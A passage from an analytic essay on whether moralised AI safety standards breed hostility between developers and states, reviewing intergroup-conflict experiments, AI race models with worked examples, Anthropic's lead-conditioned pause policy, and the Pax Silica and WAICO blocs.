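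The Democrats' expectations of one another made a bigger difference. The model predicts about 13 units of harm from someone who thought fellow Democrats would do little and 27 from someone who thought they would do a lot. The researchers measured these expectations but did not control them, so people may have followed what they took to be their group's custom, or they may have decided to be aggressive first and assumed that others felt the same. The comparison between real and empty threats is more reliable because the researchers set the threat themselves. It also shows the limits of their explanation, because most of the harm remained when the Republicans could do nothing.

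Caring more about fellow Democrats did not make people more likely to harm Republicans. The participants who were most generous to their own side tended to be more generous to the other side too. This fits Brewer's argument that loyalty and hostility are separate.

How far these results apply to a safety standard depends on what the standard says about outsiders. Two groups of companies that test their models by different methods resemble the groups with different criteria, and the experiments give little reason to expect hostility between them. But people who support AI safety standards because they fear a deadly accident see careless outsiders as a threat from the beginning, even if the companies have never had a dispute. Real signatories may well feel this sense of threat, which the artificial groups lacked.

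### When conflict makes people moralise

Threat can also come before moral conviction. D'Amore, van Zomeren and Koudenburg (2021), in *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts*, studied the Dutch dispute over Zwarte Piet, a children's festival character traditionally played in blackface. Participants, who wanted to keep the tradition, each read one of two versions of an invented news report about activists who wanted to change it. The activists had the same goal and reasons in both versions, but in one they planned a debate based on understanding and tolerance, and in the other they planned intimidation and, if necessary, violence.

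Across three experiments with 823 people, those who read about the aggressive activists moved further towards seeing their own position as a moral conviction. Anger, contempt and disgust appeared to explain the change. These participants had learned that their opponents meant to hurt people like them, but nothing new about whether the tradition was right.

This partly supports the view that rivalry comes first, since a conflict can produce the moral feeling that later seems to have caused it. But the moral feeling can still do harm. Suppose a group of signatories campaigns to cut off chips to a company that publishes its models openly. The company's engineers may have preferred openness for practical reasons, such as attracting outside programmers. After the campaign, they may see openness as a principle and be less willing to give it up in exchange for better access to chips.

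### A chance to help

Weisel (2015), in *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, tested whether the order in which people face these choices matters. He had 144 students in Jerusalem play both the optional-harm game and the optional-help game. Half played the harm game first and the rest played the help game first, and nobody learned what anyone else had done until the end.

Students who first had the chance to help the other group did less harm to it afterwards. Those who first had the chance to do harm were about as willing to help as anyone else. Students who cared more about their own group did more harm to outsiders, but only when they were offered the harmful option first.

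The students received no help from the other group between the two games, so gratitude can't explain the result. Weisel suggests that they learned from the first game which actions were available and what each one meant. If they had chosen between helping only their own side and helping everybody, helping only their own side would already have seemed unfriendly. When they were later offered a harmful option, even students inclined to be unfriendly could settle for helping only their own side, which did no harm.

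The effect came mainly from students whom a separate test had classed as "pro-social", and students who cared mostly about their own earnings did not show it. The groups were also artificial, with names like "circles" and "triangles". It is doubtful that a chance to help would have protected the NPD's supporters, because 85 per cent of contributors turned down the chance to help them at no cost to themselves. Offering such a chance seems more likely to work between groups that have not yet formed opinions of each other, such as developers in countries that are only starting to write safety standards.

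### Sacred values

A *sacred value* is one that people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students to consider hypothetical peace deals. Every deal required the participant's side to give up something that many of its members held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some versions added a material benefit. In others, the opposing side made a symbolic concession over something it held sacred.

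Among people who held the issue sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violent opposition, even though ordinary economic reasoning implies that a payment improves a deal. The symbolic concession reduced both. These people seem to have taken the offer of money as an insult, because it implied that their land or their right to return was for sale. A concession by the other side didn't imply this, and it showed that the other side was also giving up something that mattered.

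This challenges the idea that a club can always attract an outsider by offering more. In the condition for joining a club, the payment *S* counts in favour of joining, but if the club asks the outsider to give up a sacred value, a larger *S* could make joining less likely. Payments can still be useful in other cases. They helped bring China and India into the ozone treaty, and there is no sign that either country regarded CFCs as sacred.

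So it matters which parts of an AI agreement people hold sacred, and the study of Israelis and Palestinians doesn't show this. Control over a country's own data centres may be one of them. A government might accept chips in return for admitting foreign inspectors if it sees them as expensive, but be offended by the same offer if it sees them as a humiliation. The study's participants were also reacting to hypothetical deals during a violent conflict. Political leaders may be more willing than their supporters to accept money, or more afraid of being seen to accept it.

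### From people to companies and governments

None of these experiments involved AI developers or officials negotiating about AI. The participants were football fans, students and online survey respondents, mainly in Germany, Britain, the United States, Israel and the Netherlands. Weisel and Böhm note that most research showing that people are more reluctant to harm others than to withhold help comes from Western societies. Chinese engineers or officials may therefore respond differently.

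AI developers' staff may also be more committed to their group than the average person. Weisel and Böhm found more hostility among the football fans than among the students who supported mainstream parties, and thought this might be because they had recruited the fans through club websites. People who joined a company because of its position on safety may be more like those fans than like students who named a party in a survey.

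In the games, harming the other group cost no more than leaving it alone, the players were anonymous, and they met only once. A company has more reason to restrain its hostility, because if it refuses to supply a competitor, it may lose revenue, face a lawsuit, or need the competitor's help a year later. But a company can also profit from a competitor's losses. The games were designed to separate hostility from such motives, so the harmful option never earned a player or her group anything extra.

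Findings about individuals also may not apply to organisations. When 49 per cent of contributors choose harm, that describes how individuals divided. It doesn't mean that 49 per cent of companies would do the same, or that every company would be half hostile. A chief executive with strong convictions might commit thousands of employees to a feud that most of them find silly, while a lawyer who doesn't care about the moral argument might stop a feud because it would break competition law.

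Organisations could also make hostility worse. Columbus and colleagues found that people did more harm when they expected others on their own side to do harm too, and companies are good at teaching employees what colleagues expect. If managers regularly mock an outsider's safety work, an engineer may hesitate to say that some of it is good. The conversations in Halevy and colleagues' experiment didn't have this effect, but the groups had no managers and no particular reason to dislike each other.

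The experiments are probably most informative about decisions that organisations leave to individuals. Suppose an engineer discovers a flaw that affects both her company's model and a competitor's. Her company has no policy on whether to warn the competitor, and a warning would take five minutes. Her situation is close to the optional-help game, in which people often withheld free help from groups they disliked. Researchers have similar freedom when they decide whose results to trust or whom to invite to a workshop. Many small decisions like these could exclude a company even if no executive chose to exclude it.

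Governments leave fewer important decisions to one person. A decision to restrict chip exports passes through ministries, companies and allies, and officials may support it for military or commercial reasons, whatever they feel about the other country. Public feeling still matters because it affects which policies a leader can defend. But even if an experiment showed that voters would accept a loss to punish a country they consider immoral, it wouldn't show that their government would impose that loss, or that the voters' feelings would change what the government did.

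## Whether hostility between developers makes AI less safe

A company can dislike a competitor and still test its own models carefully. Hostility makes AI less safe only if it changes what developers do, for instance by making them skip precautions because they can't bear to lose. Researchers have mostly studied this with mathematical models. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016).

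### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of safety, whatever precautions the losers took. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that harms every team.

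Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's victory.

Enmity (*e*) can be high without hatred. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has high enmity towards its rival, even if it admires the rival's work.

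### How the follower limits the leader's safety

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability is greater by Δ. Capability and safety are on the same scale, so a leader with Δ = 0.2 can be up to 0.2 safer than the follower and still win.

If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower can win only with a safety below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader when

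(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

If the leader's safety is above Δ/*e*, the follower drops some precautions to get ahead, the leader drops some to stay ahead, and so on until the leader's safety falls to Δ/*e*. If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.8 if enmity is 0.25, 0.4 if it is 0.5, and 0.2 if it is 1. The chance of disaster rises from 20 to 60 to 80 per cent, although neither team has become less competent. At an enmity of 0.5, the follower gets a payoff of 0.2 by losing to a leader whose safety is 0.4, and would get no more by winning with a safety of 0.2.

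There is some evidence that people behave like the follower in this story. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that participants also responded to their opponent's most recent move. However, the experiment did not test the effect of disliking the opponent.

### What a club would gain

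Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss safety clubs, so applying their formula to one is an inference. Supporters of clubs hope that pooling chips and research will increase the members' lead, Δ, but according to the moral view, a club may also increase enmity, *e*. Suppose a club has a lead of 0.2 over an outsider whose enmity is 0.4, so its safety is 0.5. If the club doubles its lead, it can be completely safe. But if it also doubles the outsider's enmity, to 0.8, its safety is still 0.5. The club becomes safer only if its lead grows by a larger proportion than the outsider's enmity.

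If rivalry comes first, hostility (*e*) depends mainly on how much the loser stands to lose. An embargo could therefore increase hostility by showing outsiders how the winner would treat them.

In the model, every team has the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. The leader would match the follower's safety cuts even without enmity, because it can make the result safer by winning than the follower would. Outsiders' feelings about a club therefore matter more than members' feelings about outsiders, but the German study of party supporters covered only those who did the condemning.

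Enmity can also fall without companies becoming friendlier. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. This makes companies less desperate to win because the winner keeps less. If the pledge is half the profits, and companies regard money going to these causes as only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.5 has the same effect as one of about 0.28. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety then rises from 0.4 to 0.72.

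In Bova and colleagues' scheme, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor has signed it, so no company has to give up money while its rivals keep theirs. They admit that a company that won the AI race might be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

### More teams and more information

The danger also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

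| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When nobody knows any team's capability, a team that drops precautions improves its chance of winning, but it adds to the danger only if it wins. With five equal teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so each has less reason to be careful than it would with only one rival. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

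In this model, information about the teams' relative progress increases the danger, because a team that learns its rival is close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead. A team that doesn't know its position chooses a level of safety that suits the average case.

Later work on the number of competitors has mixed results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, found that dividing an industry among more companies moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, found that it also matters who competes with whom. In its simulations, developers choose between careful and careless work, and successful behaviour spreads. Careless work was less common when a few developers competed with many others and most competed with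 only a few. But a disaster in this model harms only the developers who took the risk, so the model fits harms like a faulty product better than harms like an epidemic.

### When catastrophe is worse than losing

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team with an enmity of 1 never considers a disaster worse than a rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues drop this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026. They examine whether two self-interested states might agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

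Each state either pauses, which carries no risk, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The model replaces enmity with a "winner's advantage" *W*, from 0 to 1, which covers hostility, military power and how little the loser benefits from the winner's AI. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is a multiple of the value of a safe victory and can be greater than 1.

Roussel and colleagues illustrate two levels of technological uncertainty. At the lower level, their formulas imply that two equally capable states with a *W* of 1 will each pause if the other does, provided *C* is at least about 1.6. But neither will pause while the other races unless *C* is at least about 8.9. Between those values, both would be better off if both paused, but each will race if it expects the other to. If *W* falls to 0.7, the lower threshold for *C* falls to about 0.8. Hostility therefore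 makes a pause harder here too, but a state that fears catastrophe enough will pause anyway.

A lead has a more complicated effect than in the older model. If one state leads by 0.2, it will pause whenever the follower does, but the follower will pause only if *C* is about 3.6 or more. The follower has more to gain by racing because it would probably lose if both were careful.

Suppose *C* is 2. Equal states face no risk of catastrophe if they trust each other enough to pause, and a 15 per cent risk if they don't. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses, but the follower races and wins about 38 per cent of the time, so the risk is about 6 per cent. A lead therefore lowers the risk between states that distrust each other, but raises it between states that could have paused together. If a club wants both a large lead and its rival's cooperation, the lead may make cooperation harder to get.

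Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite opinion polls, open letters and the founding of government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but a government can found an institute without thinking a catastrophe is twice as bad as a victory is good. In their model, each state also chooses only once and can't respond to what the other has done.

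### When companies can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after Amodei's call to slow the pace of AI development, examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government involvement. In its model, each company can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while knowledge of how to make AI safe improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, it risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

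If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, racing for ever is no longer stable, and they can keep pace with safety knowledge ("pacing"). At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, and pacing is more profitable for both companies. Each would then pace if it expected the other to, and the threat of a race if either breaks away can keep both pacing.

In this middle range, hostility could do harm just by making each company doubt that the other will hold back, even if no one wants a rival to fail. Even the slight distrust seen in the experiments with invented groups could therefore matter.

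Fiercer commercial competition, however, can make restraint easier. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed at which safety knowledge improves relative to a company's top speed. If the risk is constant once a company gets ahead of safety knowledge, pacing is stable when the rate of disaster is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). With α = 2 and *g* = 0.5, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers this threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. When the companies' gains mostly cancel out, racing together earns them little, so they give up less by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh don't draw this conclusion, and β measures lost profit rather than spite. Raising β also doesn't change the level of risk up to which racing is stable, so the companies could still get stuck in a race.

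Information makes Armstrong and colleagues' race more dangerous because teams choose their level of safety once and can use what they know only to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can also use information to catch a rival that breaks the arrangement. If new AI systems can be hidden until release, a company that breaks the arrangement can build up a lead before its rival notices, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. Frontier developers release AI systems repeatedly and can change their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to whether a safety standard should require them to disclose their progress.

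### A pause that depends on a lead

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing the risks of its models, took effect in February 2026. It dropped an earlier promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

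In the race model, a leader can be completely safe and still win only if its lead is at least as large as its rival's enmity, so how large a lead counts as significant depends on the rival. If a dispute over safety doubled a rival's enmity, Anthropic would need twice the lead to pause without being overtaken.

The formula supports the usual defence of a lead condition, that a careless company will win if a careful one stops, only in some cases. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, as before, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader instead commits itself to complete safety and the follower believes it, the follower can win with any safety below 0.8. The follower doesn't want a disaster either, so it chooses a level just below that. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls to about 20 per cent.

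If there is also a third team, 0.05 behind the follower, the leader's pause leaves the other two racing each other. The winner's safety falls to 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, so the pause raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 90 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues work out neither case, but the comparison suggests that Anthropic's condition makes more sense when there are several rivals than when there is only one.

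If every developer adopted the same condition, none would pause when they were level with each other, which is when the race model predicts the least safety. The newer models suggest a different promise, to pause if competitors do. Developers would need to agree on what a pause includes and have a way to check that the others were keeping the promise.

A leader may also not use its lead for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would give the United States room to do extra safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed the country would treat a safety regime as an important goal, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. In the race model, the leader always uses as much of its lead for safety as it can because it knows exactly how dangerous its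 AI is, but a leader that underestimated the danger would keep up its speed instead.

### Unmeasured enmity and shared research

Nobody appears to have measured *e* for a real developer, and Armstrong and colleagues choose their values for illustration. Measuring it would require finding out how a company's leaders compare a competitor's safe success with a disaster. Their public statements are a poor guide, since a company that wants restrictions on a rival has reason to exaggerate the threat. Games in which people pay to help or harm strangers don't measure this comparison either.

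Some people might have very high values for hostility. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. But without measurements, we can't use the formula to work out whether a moralised safety standard would lower a leader's safety from 0.8 to 0.79 or to 0.2.

The race model also leaves out what developers learn from each other about safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two players, lists as a limitation that both learn about safety at the same fixed rate. But one company may discover a way to make models safe that slows development less, and publish it. If such a discovery halved the speed that every team loses by being careful, the leader's safety would become 2Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is enmity. With a lead of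 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, the same increase as from halving enmity.

Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. They think such cooperation could succeed even if other agreements fail, because it would make whoever deployed superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

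A leader might still prefer to keep the discovery to itself. In the same example, if only the leader could be careful at half the usual loss of speed, it could be completely safe and still win, because the discovery would work like a larger lead. But this assumes the leader always wins, as it does when capabilities are known and fixed. If the follower might win, its precautions matter too, and withholding safety research from it could make the winner's AI more dangerous.

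## Whether excluded states form rival blocs

China is the best available case for studying how a state responds when other states agree on AI safety without it. It has the most capable AI developers outside the United States. In 2023 its government signed a declaration on AI risks with Western governments, and by 2026 it had founded its own international AI organisation, which now has 38 members. A US-led group concerned with AI supply chains has about 25. The dates and the founding texts only partly fit the explanation that exclusion produced a rival bloc.

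### China's seat at the summits

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and China signed its declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The invitation seems to have helped people in China who were already worried about AI. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) use dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents to trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. In their account, events such as Bletchley, which included senior figures from Chinese AI, made safety a legitimate concern for policymakers, though still less important than economic growth.

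China was less involved in the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU met without it on the first day and agreed to connect their AI safety institutes. China took part in the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign the resulting statement. The institutes' network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members, including Kenya and Singapore.

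China's absence from the network doesn't prove that anyone excluded it. China had no safety institute to send, and the two Chinese academics who wrote in China Daily that year described staying out of Western-led coalitions as a choice.

In February 2025, on the sidelines of the third summit, in Paris, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they described as China's version of an AI safety institute. It links universities, government-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry, with Tsinghua University at the centre. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. When Singer and colleagues wrote, its main function was to represent China in talks with other countries' institutes. It did not test models itself, though some of its member organisations did.

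CnAISDA's founders copied the institutes in order to talk to them, although it could be called a rival institution because China set it up after others had organised without China. They did so outside the United Nations, where China usually prefers to discuss such matters. Supporters of clubs hope for roughly this response from outsiders, but they would also want safety requirements, and CnAISDA put no new ones on Chinese developers. It also lacks the institutes' checks on companies. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions.

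The timing was also unlucky, because the new US administration was more interested in the opportunities of AI than in its dangers. It renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By early 2026 the network had also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The name change only weakly tests the view that moral language keeps outsiders away. The network now describes its purpose in purely technical terms and China is still not a member, as we would expect if the moral tone never mattered much. But the members changed the name without changing who belonged, and they probably did it to suit the US government rather than China.

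### Pax Silica

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded Pax Silica on 12 December 2025, according to *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called the declaration non-binding. The signatories want to rely less on any one supplier, act together against dumping and overcapacity, and give "trusted partners" access to everything from mineral processing to frontier models. The declaration refers once to "trustworthy systems" but contains no rule on how a developer should test or release a model.

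Ten more countries signed Pax Silica in June 2026. The European Union also joined that month, after settling an internal disagreement with France, according to Yurieva's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) gives a total of 25 signatories as of August, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI policy. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration on regulatory policy* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The United States used the summit to ask governments for lighter rules, so Pax Silica is a poor example of a bloc built on safety standards.

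American officials have described the group's purpose in two ways, neither of which has much to do with whether anyone develops AI carelessly. At the launch, the State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" and did not mean to isolate any country, VOA reported. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, was more combative in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. He presented Pax Silica as part of winning the AI race and accused unnamed opponents of using supply chains as "tools of political coercion".

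### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. In a speech the next day, Xi Jinping said that China wanted AI to remain safe, reliable and controllable, and promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years.

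*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed the agreement at the end of July, according to Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By mid-August the number of signatories had reached 38.

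The WAICO agreement has been signed, but the organisation is still taking shape. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify the agreement. He said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on building developing countries' abilities. Russia followed with a government decree that took effect on 26 November. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on a Russian business site, gives the same date for the agreement itself, so it's unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet or Russia has only finished its own paperwork.

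The two groups have different purposes so far. Pax Silica's members want secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy, while WAICO's founders want training, technology and a say in the rules. A country could want all of these, and some countries have joined both groups.

### The San Francisco Declaration and China's reply

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 distinguished more sharply between partners and adversaries. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text. In it, ten Pax Silica members call themselves "aligned partners" and promise to protect technology that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage, or too much economic power over the signatories. They also promise to protect the infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, power supplies and data networks.

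These definitions depend on who might acquire a technology and what they could do with it. A laboratory in a hostile state would count as a danger even if it tested its models more thoroughly than anyone else. Nothing in the text would count against a reckless laboratory in a member state, provided it kept its chips and software secure. The signatories also proposed five working groups, including one on "security and resilience" and another on "pro-innovation" policy.

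The Pax Silica declaration doesn't name China. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes an unnamed source who stressed this and said Pax Silica was about trusted countries building supply chains together. The newspaper also reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days.

China's foreign ministry nevertheless responded as if the declaration concerned China, objecting to "exclusive groupings" and ideological lines. On 24 November, Science and Technology Daily added that taking part in AI governance shouldn't become "a yardstick for distinguishing friends from outsiders". This is close to the complaint that the moral view predicts, but the newspaper's staff also complained of higher costs and lost markets.

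The list of signatories doesn't fit the charge of ideology very well either. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates both signed, though they are monarchies without competitive national elections. They have large energy resources and close ties to the United States. Pax Silica seems to select members for what they can supply and whose side they are on, and to give less weight to their political values than GPAI did.

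China says its own organisation, WAICO, is open to everybody. Shortly before the Trump–Xi meeting in November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The offer was easy to make because the United States was very unlikely to accept, but it lets Chinese diplomats tell other governments that only one of the two groups excludes anyone.

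### A study of fifteen institutions

A study from June 2026, the month before the signing in Shanghai, tried to measure how WAICO differs from earlier bodies. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a draft written mostly at Tsinghua University, coded 15 international agreements and institutions by how they admit members and what they emphasise. Each received 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles. The researchers then combined five of these marks:

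orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Scores can range from −2, for a body that focuses only on rights and safety, to +3. Each body also has a membership score from 0 (a small club) to 1 (open to every state). The table lists ten of the fifteen bodies.

| Institution or agreement | Who can join | Orientation | Breadth of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 |
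| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| GPAI | States that share its values | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States that share its values | −1.0 | 0.25 |
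| G7 Hiroshima process | States that share its values | −1.5 | 0.30 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap. The only existing initiative they find that is both open to every state and mainly concerned with sovereignty and development is China's own from 2023, which is a declaration and not an organisation. They describe WAICO as the start of a "second pole" in AI governance.

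Part of this pattern comes from the formula. The principle of "openness" raises a body's orientation score, and the membership scale also measures how open the body is. For example, a body that gets full marks for development and safety and nothing for the other principles has an orientation score of 0. If it then admits all states and adopts openness as a principle, it rises on the membership scale and its orientation score rises to 1, although its attitude to development and safety hasn't changed.

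The overlap doesn't explain everything. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, restricts its membership but scores +2.0. The four bodies that the researchers classed as admitting only states with shared values all score −1.0 or lower, and leaving openness out of the formula could only lower those scores.

The empty place looks less convincing because UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to every state, is already on the sovereignty-and-development side, at +1.0. It is only half a point from China's 2023 initiative, a gap equal to moving one principle by one step. If WAICO got full marks for openness, leaving that principle out would lower its score to +1.0 too.

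Across all 15 cases, the correlation between the published scores for open membership and concern with development is about 0.51. Without the two Chinese entries, WAICO and the 2023 initiative, it falls to about 0.26, which is low enough to be due to chance in so small a set. Much of the apparent link therefore depends on those two entries, and the researchers scored WAICO on what its founders promised, before it had done anything.

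Another problem is that subtracting safety treats it as the opposite of development, so a body that stresses both gets the same score as one that stresses neither. Yet the Chinese action plan published alongside the proposal for WAICO lists safety and controllability among its six principles, next to sovereignty and development. A reader who looked only at the scores could easily think China had founded an organisation opposed to AI safety.

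Some of the classifications are also open to dispute. Guey and colleagues put the institute network among the bodies that test members' values, but Singapore, a founding member, is not usually counted as a liberal democracy. They acknowledge that reasonable readers might score some cases differently. They have not yet had other people code the documents independently to see how often the scores agree, but they have published their data so that others can.

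### Three predictions about WAICO

Guey and colleagues also made testable predictions about WAICO. They expected that most members would be developing countries with little role in Western-led bodies, that WAICO would set no political condition for joining, and that few members would also belong to GPAI.

The first has held up well so far, judging from the members named in news reports. Russia is the most obvious exception, but it is not a Western insider. The second also seems right, since WAICO admitted states as different as Brazil and Iran, though an organisation that badly wants members has little reason to turn any away. Testing the third requires a full comparison of the two lists. They share at least one member, Brazil, which had belonged to GPAI since 2020.

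These results don't show why states joined. A government might sign because GPAI's talk of democratic values offended it, or because China was offering training and GPAI wasn't. The study gives some support to the second explanation. It separately scored how much each body emphasises closing the gap between rich and poor countries. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies scored high, while six of the other seven did.

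### Did exclusion cause the two groups?

Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed, so Pax Silica cannot have been the reason for the proposal. It may have made the finished organisation more attractive to China and to some of the states that joined. WAICO builds on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in October 2023. This was before the Bletchley summit and more than a year before the institute network first met without China, so that meeting cannot have prompted the Initiative.

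Two other events came early enough that they could have led China to want its own organisation. GPAI's founders made shared democratic values a condition of membership in 2020, and the United States imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. But a government with China's resources might have wanted its own organisation anyway. Guey and colleagues cite earlier research showing that China had long wanted to make rules for AI, not just follow other countries' rules.

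The purposes of the two groups suggest that safety norms are not the main cause. The groups do not separate states that accept safety rules from states that reject them, although the moral view predicts that they would. The European Union, the most cautious regulator among the 15 cases, joined Pax Silica within a few days of the United States persuading 35 countries to favour growth over strict regulation. It joined for the sake of its supply chains and kept its AI Act. Yurieva thinks the EU will probably stay in the group while continuing to regulate AI and build its own industry. She doubts that the world is simply dividing in two.

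This is good evidence that rivalry comes first. The United States and China are competing over chips, minerals and influence, and each has collected partners who can help. In The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn between them*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that they recruit differently because the United States already has a strong network of allies, whereas China has to win over uncommitted countries. An organisation open to everyone therefore suits China, whether or not it resents the conditions of other groups.

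The values tests may still have mattered in a more limited way. GPAI and its successors probably influenced what WAICO offers more than China's decision to found it. WAICO's main selling point is that a state need not adopt anyone's political model to join, which is attractive only because other bodies had asked for more. ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) quotes a Chinese position paper from July 2026 that defends each country's right to choose its own path in digital technology. China's later protest about ideological lines is part of the same argument. These statements are about sovereignty in general and don't show that GPAI's conditions drove China to act, but they suggest that the conditions helped China find a message that other governments wanted to hear.

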